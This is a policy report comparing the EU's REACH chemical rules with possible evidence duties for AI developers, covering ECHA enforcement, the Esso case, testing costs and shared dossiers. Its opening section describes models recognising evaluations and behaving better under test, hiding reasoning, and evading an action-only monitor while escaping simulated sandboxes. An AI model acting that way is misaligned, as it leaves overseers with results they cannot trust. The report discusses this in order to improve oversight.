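If an AI model works out that it is being evaluated, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, making the developer's results too favourable even if everyone involved is honest. Chemical tests don't have this problem, because a solvent has the same effect on a rat whether or not anybody is running an experiment. The nearest precedent is probably the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers put that software there on purpose, whereas a model can learn to tell evaluations from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

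Models now commonly recognize that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a review by Mowshowitz, also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

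Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it, and a careful agent might reasonably wonder about a strange scenario. But the effect on the evidence could be large. Let q be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and suppose the worst, that it always behaves well when it does. If f is its failure rate when it suspects nothing, then:

observed failure rate = (1 − q) × f

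With q at 96%, an observed rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 25% among unsuspecting cases. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure normally support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If only 4% of those tests count, the developer has 1,200 tests, which support only a claim that the rate is below one in 400.

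The situation is probably not as bad as this suggests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, yet Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox test, at 3.3%. That suggests the low rate is not just a result of the model behaving well because it suspects a test. But Anthropic says the suspicion makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in the real world.

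Testers have mostly relied on reading the model's written reasoning, which may include a remark that the scenario looks artificial. They can compare the model's behavior in runs with such remarks and in runs without them. This method is getting weaker. The UK institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what appears in their reasoning when asked to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

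An evidence duty could partly address this. It could require developers to report how often a model's output in each evaluation raised the possibility of a test, and to give the results with and without those runs. Developers could build tests from real tasks, with real files and ordinary clutter, so that there are fewer signs of a test to recognise. A developer that hosts its own model could also compare the failure rate in its tests with the rate in its logs after release. A large difference would show that the tests had been misleading, whatever the reason.

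The comparison with logs works for failures common enough to appear in ordinary use, such as an agent concealing a missing file. If a model would take a catastrophic action only once, when it was confident that nobody was testing it, the logs would contain no example until after the event.

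## How dossiers are checked and duties enforced

Poor evidence does less damage if somebody finds it and makes the company correct it. REACH splits that job between ECHA, which examines dossiers, and the member states, which penalise companies that break the law. A case can take years to pass from ECHA to a member state, and the product usually stays on sale in the meantime.

### One deficient dossier

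Suppose a company registers a solvent at 300 tonnes a year. At that volume it needs data on harm to unborn young, normally from a new animal study, but the company submits a weak read-across argument instead.

The dossier passes the completeness check because every required part contains something. Few dossiers fail at this stage. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency received 13,978 registrations and updates that year, checked 31% of them manually and sent 639 requests for missing material. It issued 151 refusals, about one for every hundred submissions, to companies that still had not supplied complete data or had not paid the fee.

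Once a company has its registration number, it may hear nothing more for years, or ever. ECHA can open a compliance check on any dossier at any time, covering all of it or only certain endpoints. Ylä-Mononen (2018), then the agency's director of evaluation, explains in the presentation *10 years of REACH evaluation* that since 2015 ECHA has concentrated on high-volume substances that people may be exposed to and that lack data on long-term effects.

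If ECHA selects the solvent, the case goes through the steps in ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022):

1. ECHA has 12 months to examine the dossier and send the company a draft decision asking for the missing study.
2. The company has 30 days to comment. ECHA considers the comments and forwards the draft to the member states, generally three to nine months later.
3. The member states have 30 days to propose amendments. If none does, ECHA adopts the decision. Otherwise the draft goes to a committee of member states, which has 60 days to reach unanimous agreement.
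4. The final decision sets a deadline for the results. All the companies that need the study have 90 days to agree on who will carry it out. They also have three months to appeal, and an appeal suspends the requests it contests.
5. After the deadline, ECHA examines what the companies have sent. If it is satisfied, it closes the case. If not, it either issues a new decision or notifies the national authorities, and invites them to consider enforcement.

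If ECHA uses its full 12 months and no member state proposes an amendment, the first three steps take 17 to 23 months. The study may take another year or more, and ECHA's guide gives no time limit for the last step.

A case takes longer if the committee cannot agree, because the European Commission then has to decide. This happened with dimethyl ether. The Commission adopted its decision in October 2019, and four companies challenged it. They lost in the General Court in 2023 and appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where the case was still pending in 2025.

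### What Esso Raffinage settled

REACH doesn't spell out what ECHA should do when a company responds to a decision with something other than the study it was told to provide. A dispute with the French company Esso Raffinage settled the question, but took more than ten years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | ECHA opens a compliance check on a substance that Esso makes |
| November 2012 | ECHA gives Esso a year to supply missing data, including a study of unborn young in rabbits |
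| November 2013 | Esso sends documents that it considers an alternative to the rabbit study |
| April 2015 | ECHA writes to the French environment ministry that Esso has broken the law, and asks it to enforce the decision |
| May 2018 | The General Court annuls ECHA's letter |
| January 2021 | The Court of Justice upholds the annulment |

The General Court of the European Union (2018) objected to the procedure ECHA had used. The court held that ECHA's letter was in effect a binding decision, because it contained a definitive finding that Esso was in breach. ECHA should therefore have followed the full procedure for adopting a decision, which meant preparing a draft, inviting the company to comment and consulting the member states.

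The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021* (2021) agreed and settled two further points:

- ECHA must examine whatever a company sends in reply, including arguments for not doing the study. REACH permits tests on vertebrates only as a last resort, so a company has to use other methods where it can, even after ECHA has asked for an animal test.
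- Only ECHA (or the Commission, when a case is referred to it) can decide whether a dossier meets the requirements. The finding binds the national authority, which can choose only the type and size of the penalty.

Germany had brought the appeal, with support from France and the Netherlands. It warned that a second full procedure would cause long delays while a potentially dangerous substance stayed on the market. ECHA sided with Esso, although the lower court had annulled ECHA's own letter. It probably did so because the lower court's reasoning also confirmed the agency's authority over national regulators.

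The Court answered that a company must still submit the study by the original deadline unless its alternative meets the legal conditions. That is reassuring in principle, but Germany's objection had merit. A company can trigger a second round of comments and consultation by sending a substitute argument, and by ECHA's timings that round adds five to eleven months.

The final judgment did not decide whether the rabbit study was necessary. Nothing in it suggests that Esso had to stop making the substance during the dispute.

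### How many dossiers ECHA checks

In 2019 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. The agency met the new target by the end of 2023, having checked 21%, according to JD Supra. By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

Those percentages make the work look more extensive than it is, because companies that make the same substance usually share a dossier and one check can cover several registrations. ECHA's 190 full checks in 2025 covered more than 1,170 registrations. Ylä-Mononen counted only about 1,800 dossiers checked in the first ten years, and announced that ECHA would start including every company that shared a dossier. Some of the later increase in coverage therefore probably comes from counting more registrations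 per check.

The table combines the 2023 figures from JD Supra, the 2024 figures from the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025), and the 2025 figures from CIRS Group:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance checks | 301 | 313 | 214, of which 24 targeted |
| Registrations covered | Over 1,750 | Almost 2,000 | Nearly 1,200 |
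| Substances covered | 274 | 272 | 196 |
| Decisions asking for more data | 251 | 208 | 208 |

ECHA narrowly missed its target for compliance checks in 2025, and blamed changes in team capacity and IT problems. At that pace, checking the remaining roughly 52,000 registrations would take more than 40 years. But the agency has no duty to check them all, and it selects dossiers that are likely to have gaps. In 2025, for example, it examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left a shared registration to submit their own data, and found almost all of them deficient. For the same reason, it might be sensible to check early on any AI developer that declines to sign the EU's Code of Practice and demonstrates compliance in its own way.

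ECHA's yearly counts of checks are a safer guide than its running totals. The total number of substances checked fell from 3,200 at the end of 2024 to 2,380 a year later, although a running total should never fall. ECHA does not appear to have published an explanation. The newer figure may cover a narrower group, since CIRS Group gives it straight after a statement about substances above 100 tonnes that companies registered before 2019. ECHA also seems to recalculate its totals each year. The total number of registrations checked rose by only 600 in 2025, about half the number checked that year, perhaps because ECHA had checked some of them before or because some were no longer active.

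The follow-up figures are also puzzling. CIRS Group reports that ECHA finished examining companies' replies for 241 substances in 2025 and referred about 30% of cases to member states for enforcement. The National Law Review gives the same figures for 2024. ECHA's annual report counts 180 follow-up decisions concluded in 2025. Decisions and substances are different units, but somebody seems to have carried the 2024 figures over to 2025.

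If the 30% figure is right for either year, compliance with ECHA's decisions may have worsened since 2018, when Ylä-Mononen put it above 85% across more than 1,400 concluded cases. But those cases may have included decisions on testing proposals, where the company itself had offered to do the study, and more recent decisions may have asked for harder studies.

### What the check rate does to incentives

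When ECHA finds that a company has not submitted a required study, the company often faces little consequence beyond having to provide it. ECHA's decision sets a new deadline, and the agency normally refers the case for enforcement only if the company does not comply. Ylä-Mononen noted that many companies updated their dossiers only after receiving a draft decision.

A simple model shows how large a fine would have to be to change this. Let C be the cost of a study, q the probability that ECHA checks the dossier, and F the fine for having left the study out. A company that cares only about money will do the study at the start if:

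q × (C + F) ≥ C, which gives F ≥ C × (1 − q)/q

If a hypothetical study cost €100,000 and ECHA checked 5% of dossiers, the fine for leaving the study out would have to be at least €1.9 million to cancel the average saving. If ECHA checked 20%, the fine would have to be at least €400,000. Raising the minimum share of dossiers checked was therefore an improvement. But if there is no fine, leaving the study out is cheaper on average at any check rate below 100%.

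Real companies also worry about lawsuits and what customers think, and a deficient dossier is more likely to be selected for a check than a sound one. Both reduce the fine needed. An AI law should still penalize the original omission, because otherwise a developer can put off an expensive evaluation until the regulator asks for it.

### Imports

Some companies never register. National inspectors carried out 2,603 controls on imports in 2024, according to the Council of the EU. 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations* (2026) reports that they found breaches of the registration duty for 7% of substances imported on their own and 32% of those imported in mixtures such as paints. The inspectors chose their targets, so these figures don't describe imports in general. The higher rate for mixtures is plausible, though, because an importer has to know what is in the mixture and work out the yearly tonnage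 of each ingredient.

Border checks can keep a product off the market. According to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026), when inspectors found a problem before releasing the goods, they almost always refused entry or had the importer correct it first. This gives the importer a strong reason to correct the problem quickly, since it cannot sell the goods until it does.

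AI models do not pass through customs. A model on a foreign server reaches European users over the internet, and anyone can copy published weights between countries in minutes. A regulator can order the developer of a hosted model to cut off access, but it cannot hold the model at the border while it examines the evidence.

### Why the product stays on sale

In the Esso Raffinage judgment, the Court of Justice described meeting the registration requirements as a precondition for continuing to make or sell a substance. In principle, then, "no data, no market" applies both when a company never submitted a dossier and when ECHA has found its dossier deficient.

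In practice, a finding by ECHA does not take the substance off the market. The company keeps its registration number, and the national authority decides what to do. REACH requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves each member state to set its own. In 2025, ECHA made 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke registrations. Its annual report mentions companies that no longer exist, companies that have stopped production, and EU sanctions as grounds, but not poor data.

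The Commission had planned to close this gap in its revision of REACH. In 2025 it discussed options with national authorities, such as limiting registrations to ten years and letting ECHA revoke the registration number of a dossier that stayed deficient. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the assessment for the revision. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not go ahead with the revision.

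A Council document suggests making smaller changes through a committee procedure, which avoids reopening the whole law. These could include updating the data requirements to cover newly recognised hazards. The procedure suits revisions to the technical annexes, but giving ECHA a new power to revoke registrations would almost certainly require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the law itself. Companies with deficient dossiers will therefore probably keep their registration numbers for some years.

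### The EU's AI Office

For general-purpose models, the AI Act avoids REACH's handover between authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models' developers, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

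The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties or refusing access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A court challenge does not normally suspend a Commission decision, whereas an appeal within ECHA suspends the disputed requests.

These powers are much stronger than ECHA's, but they are only four months old, and there is little record of how the Commission has used them. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply. The Act has no equivalent of REACH's completeness check before release.

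Staffing may limit the AI Office more than legal authority does. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other matters, such as research funding and innovation policy. If the office checked 20% of the models that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, it would have to examine 21 to 61 models.

A random 20% would be a poor choice for AI, however. ECHA has to sample because it is responsible for tens of thousands of registrations. In AI, a few frontier models probably account for much of the catastrophic risk. The office could aim to examine every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which Kumar and Manning estimate would be about 15 models a year, and sample the rest.

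### Enforcement in the United States

State penalties are far smaller than the EU's. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

By the formula above, even if a state had a 50% chance of catching an omitted evaluation, a $1 million fine would deter a developer only if the omission saved it less than $1 million. Delaying a major release by a week could cost far more. The state laws therefore depend heavily on publicity and on the risk that a developer's broken promises will be used against it in a later lawsuit.

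The federal government has shown that it can act much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the government's overall approach as licensing in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

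The episode shows that a government can take a hosted model off the market almost at once, whereas ECHA cannot remove a solvent that quickly. But it is a poor example of how to enforce an evidence duty. A company in dispute with ECHA gets a draft decision with reasons, a chance to reply and a right of appeal. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without published criteria, developers cannot know what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot judge whether it treats rival companies alike.

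Outside auditors may soon do some of the checking. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of that month, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. They will also be the auditors' clients, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

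REACH has a narrower kind of audit that AI regulators could borrow. ECHA can request an inspection of the laboratory behind a study to check whether it followed the principles of good laboratory practice. It requested 12 of these audits in 2025, 11 at random and one because of a specific concern. An AI regulator could pick a few evaluations at random from each safety report and have an auditor compare the published results with the original logs. This would take less work than reviewing the whole report, and developers would not know in advance which results the auditor would check.

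### Years for a chemical, months for a model

ECHA's procedure was designed for products that change slowly. In the Esso case, four years and nine months passed between the start of the check and the letter to the French ministry. The substance had not changed in that time, so the missing study would still have been useful.

AI models are replaced much faster than chemicals. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and by November the company had Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. If a regulator took 17 months from opening a check to making a final decision, the model would probably be obsolete by then. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading models' time horizon would be about 26 times as long after those 17 months.

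Most of that delay comes from procedure rather than science. A rat study has to wait for the rats to grow, but an AI evaluation often takes days or weeks, and a regulator with access to the model can repeat it. If AI law copied ECHA's sequence of drafts, comments and consultations, those steps would take up nearly all the time. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were much quicker, but they were voluntary, and a developer facing a large fine would want more time and more legal advice.

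Under REACH, a company in dispute can keep selling and even increase its output. An AI law could instead have the regulator freeze a hosted model at its current permissions and number of users once a deadline had passed, until the developer supplied the evidence or won its case. Disputes could then take longer without leaving the public exposed. Immediate withdrawal would be harsher on companies that turn out to be right, as Esso may have been about the rabbit testing. Nobody can freeze downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the regulator would have to check it before publication.

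## What testing costs and who pays

Stricter checks and larger fines would make producers do more testing, which someone must pay for. Before REACH became law, forecasts of its registration and testing costs ranged from under €1 billion to over €15 billion, according to *REACHing for a price tag* (2011) in the trade magazine C&I.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) compares the Commission's own 2003 forecast with later surveys of companies. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019), from a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, compares it with the industry's forecast. A third forecast came from the toxicologist Thomas Hartung and the chemist Costanza Rovida, who in 2009 called for a suspension of some tests. The figures cover different things:

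| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| €2.3 billion | Commission forecast, 2003 | Registration, testing, fees, safety data sheets and authorisation over 11 years |
| €20 to €30 billion | Cefic forecast, as ChemSec reports it | All costs of REACH to industry |
| €9.5 billion | Hartung and Rovida's forecast, 2009 | Testing over ten years |
| €2.3 billion | Commission estimate, 2018 | The 2010 and 2013 deadlines only |
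| €3 billion | ChemSec, 2019 | Registration over the full 11 years |

The second €2.3 billion figure covers only two of the three registration deadlines, so its match with the first does not show that the forecast was accurate. The 2010 deadline alone cost companies about €2.1 billion (range €1.1 to €4.1 billion), while the Commission had expected €1.15 billion. Much of the difference came from payments between companies for existing safety data, which the forecast had left out. The Commission subtracted these payments from its later total because they are a cost to the buyer but income to the seller.

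ChemSec gives no source for its €3 billion, but the figure is plausible. Before the 2018 deadline, consultants estimated that meeting it would cost up to €1.4 billion, for a total of at most €3.7 billion. The Commission's forecast, worth €2.6 billion in 2011 prices, was therefore somewhat low, and Cefic's was far too high.

ChemSec's comparison makes REACH look a little less expensive than it was, because it compares only registration, the largest cost, with Cefic's forecast for all of them. A broader study by the consultancy Technopolis, which the Commission cites, estimated that REACH cost the EU chemical industry about €650 million a year from 2004 to 2014, or about €7 billion in all, though only 31 companies supplied figures. That total is still about a third of the low end of Cefic's range.

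### Less testing than expected

The 2013 deadline shows where the money went. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a consultants' study, put the average cost at €66,288 per company for each substance, not counting ECHA's fees. With 2.31 companies per substance and 2,998 substances, the total was about €459 million. The estimate is rough, since only 86 of the 566 companies in the online survey gave enough detail to use. For substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, it compares with the 2003 forecast as follows:

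| Cost per substance, all companies together | Forecast | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and agreeing the dossier | €38,000 | €83,000 |
| Safety data sheets | €20,000 | €36,000 |
| Testing and buying data | €135,000 | €34,000 |
| Total | €193,000 | €153,000 |

Companies spent about twice as much as forecast on paperwork and about a quarter of the forecast amount on evidence. The total was fairly close to the forecast only because these errors partly cancelled out.

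The consultants suggested that companies may have spent little on evidence because they already had more data than anyone expected, or because they left out tests that the law required. They had evidence only for the second explanation, from the first German screening of dossiers. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent saving is money that companies still have to spend on the missing tests.

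Companies also submitted fewer new animal studies than forecast. In 2003 the Commission's researchers expected 2,893 studies of harm to unborn young. By March 2016 companies had submitted 369 new ones, and ECHA had decided on proposals for another 467. The researchers expected 121 cancer studies, and companies submitted 15. The forecasts also covered substances not due for registration until 2018, but substances in those lower tonnage bands do not normally need either kind of study, so the later deadline explains little of the shortfall.

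Anyone who uses REACH to argue that an evidence duty is affordable should therefore account for the evidence that companies did not produce. The same would apply to an AI law whose early costs were under budget.

### Counting the animals

Hartung and Rovida also predicted that REACH would need 54 million test animals. *European REACH legislation for chemicals may require more animals and funds* (2009), an announcement of their analysis, puts this at 20 times earlier estimates. Chemistry World reports that the official forecast was 2.6 million animals and relied on production data from 1991 to 1994, before many new members joined the EU.

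ECHA's *New study inaccurate on the number of test animals for REACH* (2009) rejected Hartung and Rovida's prediction. The agency objected that they had assumed almost twice the likely number of substances needing full data, ignored existing information and the scope for adaptations, and misread the rules on testing in a second species. It estimated that testing would use about 9 million animals and cost €1.3 billion.

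The two official forecasts differ more than threefold, and offspring probably explain much of the gap. *4.2 million and counting* (Knight, Hartung and Rovida, 2023) points out that the forecast of 2.6 million left out animals born during the test, which are the majority in many reproductive studies.

Their own count does include offspring. By December 2022, companies had used about 2.9 million animals in studies of reproduction, unborn young and repeated doses, and ECHA's decisions required about 1.3 million more, which together make up the 4.2 million. *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023) adds 0.6 to 3.2 million for other kinds of test, probably towards the lower end. That brings the total to between 4.8 and 7.4 million, which is above one official forecast, below the other and far below 54 million.

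Hartung and Rovida's prediction assumed full compliance, though, and actual compliance has fallen far short of that. ECHA has rejected 75% of the read-across arguments it examined in compliance checks, and such rejections often lead to new animal studies. The same paper estimates that the 2022 changes to the data requirements will add 3.6 to 7.0 million animals. The total could therefore pass 9 million, but 54 million still looks much too high.

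### Cost per tonne

The tonnage bands are supposed to spare small producers. The 2015 study asked companies what they had paid for each substance in each band. The table gives the medians and divides them by an example of one year's output:

| Tonnage band | Median cost per company | Example output | Cost per tonne | Companies answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | €20,000 | 5 tonnes | €4,000 | 19 |
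| 10 to 100 tonnes | €45,000 | 50 tonnes | €900 | 24 |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | €50,000 | 500 tonnes | €100 | 86 |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | €64,000 | 5,000 tonnes | €13 | 43 |

Output rises a thousandfold from the bottom band to the top, but the cost rises only about threefold, so a producer in the bottom band pays about 300 times as much per tonne as one in the top band. The samples in the lower bands are small and come from companies that had registered years before the 2018 deadline. Those companies may not be typical, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that wide.

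The bands still lower the small producer's costs. If every company had to meet the top band's requirements, the 5-tonne producer might pay €64,000 instead of €20,000. But no set of bands could make the cost per tonne equal for all companies, because a test costs the same however much of the substance a company sells. At €13 a tonne, the small producer would have about €64 to spend. The cheapest test that C&I lists, a short-term study on water fleas, cost €2,330 at a small laboratory, and a cancer study in rats could cost €790,000.

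Whether a company can afford the €20,000 registration depends on the price of its product. Suppose it sells five tonnes of a pigment a year at €50 a kilogram. Sales are €250,000, so registration costs 8% of one year's revenue. If the product is instead a filler that sells for €2 a kilogram, the same five tonnes bring in only €10,000 and registration costs two years' revenue. The company will probably stop selling the filler in the EU.

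### Small firms, withdrawn substances and innovation

According to the European Commission's 2018 report, the products that companies withdrew for economic reasons were mainly speciality chemicals with low volumes and low margins. In the survey, 31% of companies said that a substance they had used or sold had left the market because of the 2013 deadline.

That figure counts companies that noticed a withdrawal, so it does not show how many substances left the market. ECHA's records are more direct but hard to interpret. Companies had announced plans to register 3,103 substances by the 2013 deadline and did not register 933 of them, but they also registered 828 that nobody had announced. Companies would have dropped some products anyway because they were old or unprofitable. The Commission found no sign of a major shortage across the EU.

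Most companies absorbed the cost of registration, and about a fifth raised prices. In a telephone survey, 9% said they had changed production to fall into a lower tonnage band or avoid registration.

Small firms appear to have paid slightly more per substance than large ones in most tonnage bands, though the samples are too small to be sure. Small firms also had less money and fewer specialists. In a separate consultation on the EU laws that burden small firms most, REACH came first by a wide margin. ECHA charges small firms lower fees, but fees were only 11% of their costs for a typical substance at 100 to 1,000 tonnes.

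The evidence on innovation is mixed. Thirty-five percent of companies thought REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, while 11% thought it had increased it. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work, but 23% had launched products or services using knowledge gained from compliance. Companies registered about 195 new substances a year, and ECHA saw no sign that REACH had worsened the earlier trend.

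This is weak evidence that REACH did no harm, because nobody knows how many substances companies would have invented without it. But it fits with the fact that REACH removed the disadvantage in testing that new chemicals used to face.

### How the Commission estimated the benefits

In 2003 the Commission expected the law to bring health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years. It took this figure from an "illustrative scenario" that it developed with support from the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Nobody had measured how much disease the unregistered chemicals were causing. By 2018 the Commission had not produced a new estimate of the law's overall benefits.

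Later studies measured parts of the effect. One estimated that less skin disease and asthma among workers saved about €2 billion between 2004 and 2013, but it used data from only two countries and could not separate REACH from other safety measures. Another estimated that controls on 13 carcinogens would prevent 1.4 million cancer deaths, though those controls date back to 1995, long before REACH.

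The information companies gave their customers changed more measurably. Among 7,709 substances listed in both an older and a newer database, companies' own cancer classifications rose by 284% between 2005 and 2016. About half of the companies surveyed said that REACH had led them to improve their safety measures. Warnings let people take precautions, but neither figure measures how many people avoided illness.

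If the true benefit of REACH were a tenth of the estimated €50 billion, it would still exceed the €3 billion cost of registration, but not the broader cost estimate of €7 billion. The benefits of an AI law would be more uncertain, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often the worst harms it aims to prevent would occur.

### One substance, one dossier

REACH reduces repeat testing by making companies that register the same substance submit most of their data together. It works like this:

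1. The companies form a group to compare the data they already have and agree on what is missing.
2. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the shared dossier.
3. The others buy a "letter of access", which gives them the right to rely on the shared data, and submit details of their own company and tonnage.

Members must divide the costs fairly, transparently and without discrimination. A company pays only for the data that its own tonnage requires, so one registering 5 tonnes does not have to help fund a 90-day rat study.

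C&I reported in 2011 that owners of old test data could charge for it as if they were doing the test today. Suppose a large company spent €60,000 on a study in 1995 that would now cost €150,000. If two newcomers each pay a third of the current price, the owner receives €100,000, which is more than it spent, and keeps the study. Large producers own most safety data, so small producers tend to pay them.

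Companies had brought only 61 formal disputes over data sharing to ECHA by January 2017. In one, more than 70 companies complained together, and in another a company accused the lead registrant of refusing access to keep out competition. Confidentiality clauses may partly explain the low number. A British trade association told C&I that its members kept quiet about prices because they feared losing their right to the data.

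In 2016 the EU began requiring groups to itemise their costs and separate the cost of studies from administrative costs. ECHA can also let a newcomer register under the joint dossier if the newcomer has made every effort to reach an agreement and the existing members have blocked one. An AI law that relied on shared evidence would need both rules from the start.

The cost of keeping dossiers up to date is the hardest to share. ECHA warned that companies were increasingly reluctant to act as lead registrant after the last registration deadline, because the lead registrant does most of the later work. Some companies also complained of free-riding when a dossier needed an update.

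### Paying for the same data again

When Britain left the EU, ECHA did not pass its data to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Great Britain had copied REACH into its own law, so companies had to register about 20,000 substances again. Most of the cost would come from buying access to data that European groups had already given ECHA.

*Summary of responses and government response* (2026), from Defra, the British environment department, puts that cost at about £2 billion (range £1.3 to £3.3 billion). This is about £100,000 per substance, mostly for information that already exists. The total is similar to what the Commission had expected the original system to cost the whole EU.

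The government moved the first deadline from October 2021 to 2023 and then to 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *Defra Publishes Summary of Responses and Government Response* describes a 2025 consultation on moving it to 2029. In March 2026 the government settled on a lighter model. Companies will submit their conclusions about a substance's hazards without all the underlying data, which the regulator will be able to request when it needs them. Britain will also follow EU decisions unless it has compelling reasons not to. *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the government consulted on the legal text until 10 November.

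Nearly 90% of large and medium-sized businesses agreed that dropping the detailed data would not compromise health or the environment, but most of the few campaign groups that responded disagreed. Industry is still unhappy about the remaining bill, which it puts at over £500 million (Manufacturing Chemist, *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill*).

The compromise seems sensible, but it works only because another regulator holds the full dossiers and does most of the checking. If every country accepted conclusions without data, nobody could find the errors.

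### What an AI dossier might cost

AI tests require computing power, which is cheap compared with training, and human labor, which is often expensive. The two invented models from the discussion of training compute illustrate this. The larger has 400 billion parameters and costs about $50 million to train, and the smaller has 70 billion and costs about $9 million.

Suppose each developer must supply three kinds of evidence, at these assumed prices:

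- **Agent tests.** The model attempts 228 tasks six times each, using 10 million tokens per attempt. The chips cost $2 an hour and run a tenth as efficiently as in training.
- **Human comparison.** Three professionals attempt each of 100 new tasks, at 40 hours per attempt and $100 an hour.
- **Outside red-teaming**, in which specialists try to make the model do something dangerous. Ten of them work for six weeks at $150 an hour.

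| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | $152,000 | $27,000 |
| Human comparison | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Outside red-teaming | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Total | $1.7 million | $1.6 million |
| Share of training cost | 3% | 18% |

The agent tests cost each developer about 0.3% of its training bill, because a smaller model is cheaper to run as well as to train. The human work costs the same for both, so it takes up six times as large a share of the smaller developer's training bill. A start-up that spent $100,000 fine-tuning somebody else's model would have to spend 16 times its training budget on testing. REACH has the same problem with cost per tonne, and a law could reduce it in the same way, by requiring fewer kinds of study from smaller developers.

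These shares would be lower if measured against everything a developer spends, including salaries and failed experiments, and higher if the law required tests for more dangers, since each might need its own specialists.

For common failures, by contrast, the number of tests required under the rule of three rises in proportion to use if the law limits total failures. At two minutes per answer and $30 an hour, a service with a million daily uses would spend $30,000 to check 30,000 answers, and one with a billion would spend $30 million to check 30 million. Both would spend 3 cents for each daily use, so the small service has no disadvantage in cost per use. A chemical company cannot scale its tests down in this way, because a rat study on a 5-tonne substance needs as many rats as one on a 500-tonne substance.

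The cost of human comparison could rise quickly, because testers need longer tasks as METR's time horizon grows. With tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, the comparison above would cost $60 million, more than training the larger model. It would also take a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Testers will have to use fewer tasks, or find ways to judge long projects without having people repeat them.

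### Expert time and delay

More funding does not quickly increase the number of experts. On the assumptions above, red-teaming 15 frontier models a year would take about 20 full-time specialists for each type of danger. Finding them is manageable in software security, where many people have the skills, but harder for pathogens. Developers and any regulator that plans to check their work also want to hire the same people.

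Chemical companies face a similar difficulty, but on a slower timetable. Cefic's *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier* lists toxicologists, exposure assessors and lawyers among the staff needed, and some studies take three or four years. Phased deadlines allowed most existing substances to stay on sale during that work.

A developer that must finish testing before release loses sales while it waits. If it expects a new model to earn $2 billion in its first year, each week of delay postpones about $38 million of revenue, over 20 times the cost of the tests in the table. Developers will therefore press harder for quick tests than for cheap ones. Regulators can shorten the delay by agreeing the test plan before training ends and letting testers practise on early versions of the model, as long as the testers repeat the important tests on the final version.

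### What AI developers could share

The developer of a base model could act as the lead registrant for businesses that fine-tune it. Suppose 200 businesses adapt the smaller model. If each produced a full dossier, the total cost would be about $320 million. If the developer produced one for $1.6 million and each business spent $50,000 testing its own changes, the total would be under $12 million.

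Reusing the original test results saves money only where they still apply. Evidence about what the base model can do is a reasonable starting point, but fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards, so each business would have to retest them.

The developer might also compete with its customers, which would give it a reason to overcharge them for access to the dossier. A law could limit the price to a share of what the tests actually cost, instead of allowing developers to charge for old studies at current prices, as was early practice under REACH. An open-weight developer has no contract with most of the people who download its model, so a simpler rule would require it to publish the dossier with the weights, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

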